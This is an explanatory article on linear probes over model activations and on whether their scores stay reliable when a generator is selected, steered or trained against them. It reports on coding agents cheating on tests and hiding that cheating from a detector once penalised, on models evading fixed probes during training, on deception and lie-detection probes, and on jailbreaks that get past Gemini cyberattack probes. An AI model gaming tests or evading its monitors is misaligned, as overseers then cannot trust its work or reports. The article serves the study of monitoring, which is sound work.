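# Linear probes on frozen embeddings: do they stay faithful when a generator is optimised against them?

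## What a linear probe on a frozen encoder is, and what it means to optimise against it

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of an input from the internal activations of a neural network already trained for another purpose. For example, a probe might predict toxicity from a language model's activations, or beauty from an image model's. Researchers first built probes to study networks, but now also use them to filter a generative model's outputs, steer the model while it runs, and train it. These newer uses all involve deliberately raising or lowering the probe's score, and a probe that otherwise measures the property well may stop doing so under this optimisation.

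### Encoder, embedding, probe, generator

The encoder is the network whose internal numbers the probe reads. For each input it computes an embedding, a vector of numbers h; inside a language model the same thing usually goes by the name of activation, and there is one for every layer and every token (a word or fragment of a word). The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers plus an offset:

score(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

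The weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples. Logistic regression, the usual method, turns the score into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and fitting searches for the w and b that make the labels most probable. For example, if an embedding has only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then h = (1.0, 0.3) has a score of 1.2 and a probability of about 0.77. Adding (1, 2), or any multiple of it, to h leaves the score at 1.2. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses an image encoder with embeddings of 384 numbers for some of its experiments. A probe's score there fixes an embedding's position along one direction, and the embedding can move in the other 383 without changing the score.

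Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the method for image classifiers. They noted that fitting the probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They also pointed out that a later layer cannot hold more information about a picture than its pixels, yet a linear classifier predicts the picture's class far more accurately from later layers than from early ones. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a concept from a layer, and not only whether the layer contains it.

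For example, Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained probes to detect toxicity in a language model's replies. They gave the model toxic prompts from a dataset of online comments and let it write up to 64 tokens in reply. They averaged the activations over each reply, separately for each of the model's 34 layers. An existing toxicity classifier rated every reply between 0 and 1, and replies at 0.5 or above counted as toxic. They then trained each probe by logistic regression on one layer's averages. Such a probe can be used as a filter by scoring each new reply and withholding those above a threshold. Because the labels came from another classifier, the probe learns that classifier's definition of "toxic", including its mistakes, before any optimisation begins.

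The generator is the model whose text, images or sequences the probe scores. In the toxicity example, the generator and the encoder are one network, but they can be separate. Researchers often measure how well a probe separates two groups by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

### What "frozen" refers to

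"Frozen probe" has two meanings in this literature, and they describe very different experiments.

In one arrangement, the encoder is a separate network that reads the generator's finished output, and its weights stay fixed while the generator is trained. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places a linear probe on a small, frozen judge model to predict whether an answer meets a written criterion. The probe used as a reward was trained on 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. The encoder can also be a saved copy of the generator from before training, as in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), although the probes in that paper are small attention networks rather than strictly linear ones.

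In the other case, only the probe's w and b stay fixed. The probe reads the generator's activations, which change with every training step. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses "frozen" in this sense. It is clearer to call this a fixed probe and keep "frozen encoder" for the first case.

| What the probe reads | Encoder weights | Probe weights | How the score can improve while the outputs do not |
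|---|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs, through a separate network or a saved copy | Fixed | Fixed | The generator produces outputs that the probe misjudges |
| The generator's own activations | Change | Fixed | The activations shift, even for the same output |
| The generator's own activations | Change | Refitted during training | The activations shift faster than the refits, or into a form that no linear probe reads |

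A fixed probe can degrade even when nobody optimises against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a language model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the run, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore avoids roughly half of the drop, but the comparison cannot show whether the rest reflects lost information.

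The probe's threshold may also be the only part that becomes outdated. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a fixed probe to predict whether a question's answer is derivable, with positive scores meaning yes. In ten training runs that went wrong, underivable questions came to average between +2 and +13, so the probe failed badly at its old cutoff of zero. But derivable questions averaged +22 to +27, and the probe still ranked questions almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

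The two meanings help explain some findings that look contradictory. Libon and colleagues report that models quickly evade frozen probes, while Fel and colleagues, using the same two language models and much of the same data, report good results from a frozen reader. Libon's probes were fixed, but they read activations that changed during training, and the training signal passed through the probes into those activations. Fel's best reader used activations from a saved copy of the model. When Fel and colleagues reran the Libon set-up, the AUROC of the original probe on the trained model fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates; with a reward from the saved copy, it was still 0.84. These were single runs. They also found that a probe on the changing activations did about as well as the saved copy (0.84 to 0.86) when its score was used only as a reward. Freezing the encoder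 therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, and how the score enters training may matter more.

### Four uses of the score

People use probes for four jobs. Each involves an optimiser, which can be anything from a sorting step to a training algorithm, that looks for better scores. The jobs differ in what the optimiser can change.

**Selecting samples.** Best-of-n sampling draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes only which outputs are kept, not the outputs themselves or the generator's weights and activations. If the generator produces text that the probe badly overrates once in a million samples, a user drawing 16 samples will almost never see it, but a user drawing a million probably will.

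In **steering**, the optimiser changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the model's weights alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. The vector v can be the probe's weights w or the mean difference, which is the average embedding of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. *DAPI* (2025) describes a method that fits a probe for each category of toxicity and subtracts the matching vector from the model's last hidden state. If v = w, the score rises by α(w·w) at the point of intervention, whatever the text. With w = (2, −1) and α = 1, the rise is always 5. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the steering worked, and one has to check the output.

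**Reward in reinforcement learning.** The generator produces samples, the probe scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring samples more likely. This can shift the outputs further than selection can, since an output that was once extremely rare can become the usual one. Trainers commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from the original.

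A gradient gives the change to each weight in a model that would raise the score fastest. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding is the probe's weight vector w at every point, so training always has the same direction in which to push the embedding. Libon and colleagues push in the opposite direction to lower the score, using a loss of max(0, 1 + score) on each token. This loss reaches zero once the probe places the token on the harmless side with a margin of 1.

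One equation separates the last two uses. Write π(y) for the probability that the generator produces output y, and s(y) for the score. The average score changes with the generator's weights θ as follows (Fel and colleagues give a version for whole sequences of tokens):

∇E[s] = E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇s(y) ]

The first term on the right side changes how often each output occurs. The term E[∇s(y)] changes the score of a fixed output. It is nonzero only if the encoder shares weights with the generator, so it is zero when the encoder is frozen. When the generator is its own encoder, a trainer can drop the term by treating the score as a constant when computing the gradient, as reinforcement learning normally does with rewards. The activations still change from one update to the next, because the weights that produce them change. With images, a gradient can also pass through a frozen encoder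 into the picture itself, because pixel values are continuous. Engineers have done this with the aesthetic predictor from the open-data group LAION.

### Decodable, causally used, reliable under optimisation

A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from the embedding on held-out data. Information in the embedding is causally used if altering it changes the model's output in the way expected for that concept. A probe's score is reliable under optimisation if it still tracks the concept after someone has selected, steered or trained for that score. Writers often conflate these claims, and the uses above do not all require the same ones. Steering requires causal use, but a filter that reads finished text through a separate network can work well even if nothing inside the generator corresponds to the concept.

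A probe can decode information that a network does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where some property of the sentences never varied. If every sentence were in the past tense, for example, tense could not help a model with its task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the embeddings. Linear probes can also tell toxic from harmless proteins using the activations of the protein generator ProGen2, but *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) warns, based on its steering results, that "decodability does not guarantee controllability". Poor control alone does not show whether the model ignores the information or uses it in some form that adding a vector does not affect.

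A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks the information. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and gave it a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model answered about 95% of held-out problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations was correct on about 20%.

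A probe's reading of a concept may not be robust even when the concept causally affects the model's output. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which every landbird stood on land and every waterbird by water. Under ordinary training, the classifier came to rely on the background, and its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%, compared with 93% or more for versions trained not to rely on it. The background was also easy to decode from the model. The researchers then penalised the classifier's dependence on the background along one fixed direction, the mean difference measured before training. Accuracy improved, but the encoder began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Re-estimating the direction throughout training let the penalty track this change.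 The experiment used a classifier rather than a generator, but the geometry is the same for any probe that reads a network still being trained.

This failure is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For a probe, the reason is partly statistical. Each score can be treated as the true amount of the concept plus an error. The errors roughly cancel over ordinary outputs, but not among the highest scores, because a large error in the right direction is one way to get a high score. The harder the search, the more of the winning score tends to be error. Training can also produce embeddings unlike any in the probe's fitting data, where nobody has checked how large the errors are. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for stalls or falls. Freezing the encoder does not prevent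 this. When Fel and colleagues kept training against a harmfulness score from a saved copy of the encoder, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Alain and Bengio, who had earlier compared their probes to thermometers, required that taking the measurement never influence the model.

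## Fitting a probe and checking what its accuracy shows

Fitting a linear probe is an ordinary regression, and most of the choices that determine what the probe measures come before or after the regression. A good score on held-out examples does not show which property of the examples the probe relies on.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose a layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues compare layers on validation data and keep the earliest one with the highest AUROC, usually near the middle of the network. For two of their probes, this rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model, so they chose later layers by testing on a separate role-play dataset, as the original developers had done. Early layers hold a lot of information about individual words, so a probe fitted there can do well on data like its training set and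 poorly on other data.

A probe can also use many layers at once. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects a coding agent's attempts to cheat on its tests. It fits 88 logistic regressions, one for each combination of 22 layers, two sets of tokens (the whole reply or only the code) and two pooling methods, and adds up their standardised scores. The sum is still linear in the pooled activations.

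Pooling turns the activations of all the tokens in a text into a single score. The usual options are to read only the last token or to average over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ + b

Averaging works badly if the concept appears in a small part of a long text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains an attack of 100 tokens that score +10 each, and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

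Taking the highest value of a running average instead cut the misses on long prompts to 1.73%, but it raised false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8.20% to 75.41%, since any stretch of text can then trigger the alarm. Training on long prompts also helped. It cut the share of long attacks missed by an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much.

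The next step is to collect labels, and how they are defined can matter more than which layer the probe reads. Jiang and colleagues compared labels that counted every attempt to cheat, such as deleting a failing test, with labels that counted only attempts that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. When the agent could edit its tests, activation-based detectors trained on successful cheating detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.133 to 0.650, compared with 0.962 to 0.998 for detectors trained on all attempts. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector ranks cheating below honest work more often than not, which is unsurprising here because the training data labelled failed cheating as negative. Prompts also matter. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt (the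 standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and much less to layer and pooling.

The regression then minimises the prediction error plus a regularisation penalty, λ‖w‖², on the size of the weights. The penalty is needed because embeddings have so many coordinates. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, fitted probes to 2,152 prompts using Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. A probe of that size could classify every training prompt correctly even if the labels were random, so only its accuracy on other prompts is informative.

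A random split into training and test examples is not enough either, because attempts at the same programming problem can fall on both sides, and a probe can then benefit from recognising the problem. Jiang and colleagues put all attempts at a given problem in the same set, with 375 problems for training and 315 for testing. Kramár and colleagues also changed the kind of text, using ordinary harmless prompts unrelated to coding for validation and ones entirely about coding for testing. If the data covers several topics or formats, one can leave each out in turn, refit the probe on the rest and test it on the one left out.

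The last step is to check calibration. A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the examples it gives a probability of 0.8 are positive, and likewise for other values. One sorts held-out examples into bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with its share of positives. Calibration also depends on how common positives are. Training sets often contain equal numbers of both classes, but in use perhaps one example in 1,000 is positive. If nothing else changes, the correct score, in log-odds, is then lower by ln 999, or about 6.9. A score of 4 therefore means a probability of about 98% in the balanced data but about 5% in use.

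A probe used as a filter needs only a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on validation data by minimising a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. A good threshold is not enough when the probe is used as a reward, because training responds to differences across the whole range of scores.

### Memorisation and control tasks

A probe can do well on new sentences by memorising words. In part-of-speech tagging, for instance, a probe that identifies the word "the" from its embedding and has stored the matching tag needs no grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure this. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. The encoder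 cannot have learned these random tags, so the probe must recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that embeds words in context. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
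|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressed to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are nearly equal on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Even the ordinary linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags. A suitable weight penalty or fewer training sentences also improved selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not improve it consistently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Choosing a layer by accuracy alone may therefore favour the one where words are easiest to identify.

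*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word's control tag never changes with context, while its part of speech can ("love" can be a noun or a verb), so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. Labels that are easy to learn from the embeddings take few bits.

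The method can also be adapted to labels that do not belong to single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help solve a task when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and refitted the probe. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they must detect more than position. For a toxicity probe, one could shuffle the labels within each topic and refit the probe, and any AUROC above 0.5 would then come from topic.

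A probe can also compute part of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang found that their nonlinear probe often mislabelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, while their linear probe did so much less often. They suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate signals for "proper noun" and "plural". A linear probe cannot combine signals in this way, but it can add them, so a toxicity score may be the sum of signals for insults, swearing and hostile topics, even if the encoder has no single representation of toxicity.

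In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe limited to the main axis of variation in the activations had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, and one using three to five axes exceeded 0.90. The paper treats this as evidence against a single direction for deception. But a linear probe that uses several axes still projects the activations onto one direction, so the result only shows that this direction is not the main axis.

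Some monitors ask the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the activations that follow. The question causes extra computation, so a good score does not show that the information was there while the model was writing. In Jiang and colleagues' coding experiments, most of the information was already there, since the best reading of the original activations reached 0.987, compared with 0.990 to 0.993 for probes that used the question.

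### Topic, length and format

A probe with high selectivity may still rely on a feature that is only correlated with the concept. For example, a probe that detects formatting instead of the concept can have high selectivity, because formatting does not help it predict random labels.

Devbunova studied probes meant to detect whether a language model is facing a test or ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova separated purpose from format by adding opening lines from a dialogue test and chat messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages, which initially had medians of 248 and 113 characters. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

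| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue test | Chat messages | Chat rewritten as benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned format almost exclusively. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

For example, suppose being a test moves the embedding by 1 unit in one direction, benchmark format moves it by 3 units in a perpendicular direction, and the two always occur together in the training data. The mean difference is then (1, 3). A regression with a squared penalty finds the same direction, because it separates the classes with the smallest weights. With w = (1, 3), tests score 1 + 9 = 10 points more than ordinary chats, and 9 of those points come from format. A chat message in benchmark format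 also scores 9 points more than ordinary chats, so the probe classifies it as a test.

The probe trained on all four sets may have succeeded by learning to recognise the source of the prompts, because both sets of chat prompts came from ShareGPT and neither set of test prompts did. The examples used to measure its accuracy came from the same four sets, so that accuracy can't rule this out. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although both are benchmarks.

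System prompts create a similar problem for lie detectors. Von Klinski and colleagues had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared the answers with the models' normal ones. The false answers all followed a character's system prompt, while the true ones followed the default prompt. In this setup, most existing probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe whose training pairs had shared a system prompt barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

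Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether the probes confuse honesty with following instructions. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test, and one scored 0.032, so it almost always ranked the false answer that followed the instruction above the true answer that didn't. They then trained a linear probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely. It reached 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

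### Transfer to other text

Labelled text often comes from people or from models other than the generator, and a probe fitted to it may not work on the generator's own outputs. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts known facts, usually ones given earlier in the same transcript. Most of the models they probed had written none of this text. The researchers balanced the data for length and number of messages, and they added text by other authors where models had produced their own lies, so that authorship would not reveal the label.

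They then ran models as agents, sometimes with instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The strongest probes, which were not linear, distinguished steps towards the hidden task from other steps with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977. The probes may have had an advantage, because every step towards the hidden task came from an agent with the secret instruction. The agent's activations could contain traces of that instruction, which the text monitors did not see. The result shows that training on other authors' text can work, but it does not measure how much better the agents' own runs would have been as training data.

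A study by von Klinski and colleagues allows a rough comparison of two lie-detection probes. One was trained on simple factual statements that researchers inserted as the model's replies, and the other on answers the model generated after being instructed to be honest or to deceive. On the model's own answers, they scored 0.899 and 0.901 respectively. With a shared character prompt, the probe trained on inserted statements still scored 0.885, while the one trained on the model's own answers fell to 0.328. The probes differ in other ways too, but training on the model's own text did not make up for system prompts that revealed the label.

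A probe can also miss an attack when the form of the request changes. Kramár and colleagues' mean-pooled linear probe missed 63.32% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 70.48% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising a request to get past safeguards. The attention-based probe that they selected for further experiments missed only 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks and 2.41% of the jailbreaks, but it missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. All of these attacks were user prompts, so the figures do not measure how well the probes would work on Gemini's own replies.

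### Correlates under optimisation

A correlated feature causes no errors as long as it occurs with the concept. The probe with weights (1, 3) would classify ordinary tests and chats perfectly, including held-out examples from the same sources. But a generator rewarded for the probe's score can change only the format, which earns 9 points, whereas changing the concept earns 1. If both changes are equally easy, training will mostly change the format. A generator can exploit length in the same way, and replies often get longer during reinforcement learning.

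Jiang and colleagues tested a classifier that used only weighted word counts and had an AUROC of 0.953 on held-out problems. When they penalised a coding agent according to the classifier's score, the classifier's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by training step 240. Cheating had returned to 46% of those solutions, but the cheating code now contained few comments. With a different classifier, which used 22 features of the final code and tests, the AUROC was still 0.98 and only 1.2% of passing solutions involved cheating. The results probably differ because an agent can easily cheat without writing comments, but not without leaving traces in the code and tests. Neither classifier used activations.

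Several checks can expose such correlates before training begins. One is to compare matched pairs that differ in the concept but share the suspected correlate. Jiang and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each programming problem, so a detector gains nothing from recognising problems that invite cheating. Another is to edit the correlate while keeping the concept fixed, as Devbunova did with format. The edits also need checking. Some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts accidentally included answers, and the probe classified only 55 to 70% of them as tests. After these were removed, the figure rose to 94 to 95%, so the faulty edits had made the probe look better than it was.

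It also helps to fit a baseline that uses only words or length. In the coding experiments, a baseline using word counts reached an AUROC of 0.953, close to the combined linear probes' 0.974. With such a small gap, overall AUROC is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. The probe's performance on examples that the baseline gets wrong is more informative.

These checks cover only the correlates that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, a newer model, one lie detector passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific correlates almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

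## Testing whether the model uses what the probe detects

A probe can detect exactly the intended concept even if the network's output doesn't depend on that information. To test for this dependence, researchers change the information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

### The ablation test

The simplest change is to remove the probe's direction, which researchers call ablation. One fits a probe at some layer and divides its weights by their length to get a unit vector ŵ. While the model processes new inputs, one replaces each activation h at that layer with

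h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

One test subtracts the part of h that lies along the probe's direction. In the earlier example, with w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (1.0, 0.3), this gives h′ = (0.32, 0.64). Every activation changed this way scores −0.5, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. Researchers then run the later layers on h′ and compare the model's behaviour with that in a normal run.

Removing any direction can disturb a model, so researchers repeat the test with random directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested a direction linked to derailed responses from a language model. In two splits of the data, removing that direction cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5, out of 50 each. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*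 (2026) lacks this comparison. Removing the direction for one moral value harmed text about that value more than text about other values, but the paper calls these checks preliminary because interfering with any stable direction might have a similar effect.

The random directions should also remove about as much of the activation as the direction being tested. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually captures very little of the activation, so removing it disturbs the model much less than removing a direction along which activations vary strongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They took the mean difference between text and image representations in models that handle both, and removed that direction while the models answered questions in plain text. In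 Chameleon-7B, accuracy on a navigation task fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on Boolean logic rose by 5.6. They then compared the direction with random ones that removed about as much of the activation across the model's first eight layers. The real direction lowered spatial accuracy by 15.2 points more than logical accuracy. For the matched random directions, the same difference averaged −1.9 points.

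Ablating a direction at one layer may not remove its information, because later layers can write it back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that abandon their initial answers, therefore removes its direction at every layer. This also affects the initial answers, so the paper compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. As a further control, it removes a direction that had failed an earlier test. If that also changed the behaviour, the effect would probably come from general damage to the model.

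### Early evidence that decodable information can go unused

The experiment Belinkov describes, in which some properties do not vary in the training data, comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020). The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense. In a comparison set of the same size, tense varied. The researchers then froze the networks and fitted small probes, nonlinear in this case, to predict the tense of new sentences.

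For one network, the probe was correct on 82.8% of sentences when tense had been constant in training and on 82.9% when it had varied. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, and with four kinds of network. The largest drop from holding a property constant was 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When one network started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

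Networks can also pick up irrelevant information during training. In an artificial task, the networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. Probes still detected the c well above chance, although less accurately in smaller networks.

These experiments show that a property can be decodable when the task does not require it, but they do not quite show that the trained network ignores the property. The network's answers might still change with tense, because training on sentences in one tense does not penalise this.

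In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the properties that a probe detects. They removed a property from the embeddings by iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated both steps with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then let BERT predict words from the altered embeddings. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

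The table gives percentages for the final layer, where BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly. The figures in brackets are the scores from always guessing the most common label.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
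| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could predict phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT does seem to use it. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 of the embeddings' 768 dimensions, which ruins word prediction whichever dimensions are removed.

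A null result of this kind applies only to one layer and one task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to output, so it had little need for phrase boundaries. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. Phrase boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers than at the end. An average can also hide large differences between types of words. With the word hidden, removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

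### Parts of a direction that affect the output

Ablating a whole direction does not show which of its components matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split an existing probe direction into components. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as "True" or "False". The probe direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

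To break up the activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 16,384. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero on most inputs. The probe's score is then approximately a sum over features:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in fᵢ alters the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though this is about 20 times as many as chance would produce. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for other cutoffs.

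The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model always answered "True" or "False", so these flips were not a sign that it had stopped functioning.

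The difference between shared and probe-only features is smaller in the repeat tests. Over five runs, the averages were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The random features are also a weak control. They match the other groups in number, but because most features are inactive on any given input, removing 16 at random barely changes the activation.

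The researchers started from a direction already known to be causal, and removing it entirely flipped 18.1% of answers, so the study does not show that the probe detected unused information. Their result concerns which features carry that effect. In a further comparison, they selected features by both alignment with the probe and strength on actual inputs. The table compares groups of 16 features.

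| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that contribute most to the probe's actual score therefore also flip the most answers, which makes the paper's title somewhat misleading. Identifying causal features from the probe's weights alone fails here because a feature can be closely aligned with the probe and still be inactive most of the time.

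The flips did not make the model more honest either. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Removing evidence of truth seems to push the model towards "False", whatever the correct answer is.

Two further results limit what such an analysis can show. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe under different weight penalties. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but its most heavily weighted features changed almost completely. With the strongest penalty, the overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unpenalised probe was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there is no single answer to which features such a probe relies on. The researchers also tried the method on a probe for cheating in code, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing features changed about a third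 of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction but almost none on the real activations.

The poor result for gradients matters because gradients take much less computation than ablations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a language model's loss gradient lies along a probe's directions, compared with a random subspace of the same dimension. For part of speech in a billion-parameter model, this share peaked early in training and then declined, though part of speech remained decodable. The model may have come to depend less on those directions. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that gradients poorly predict the effect of removing a feature entirely.

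### Separate circuits for the probe and the output

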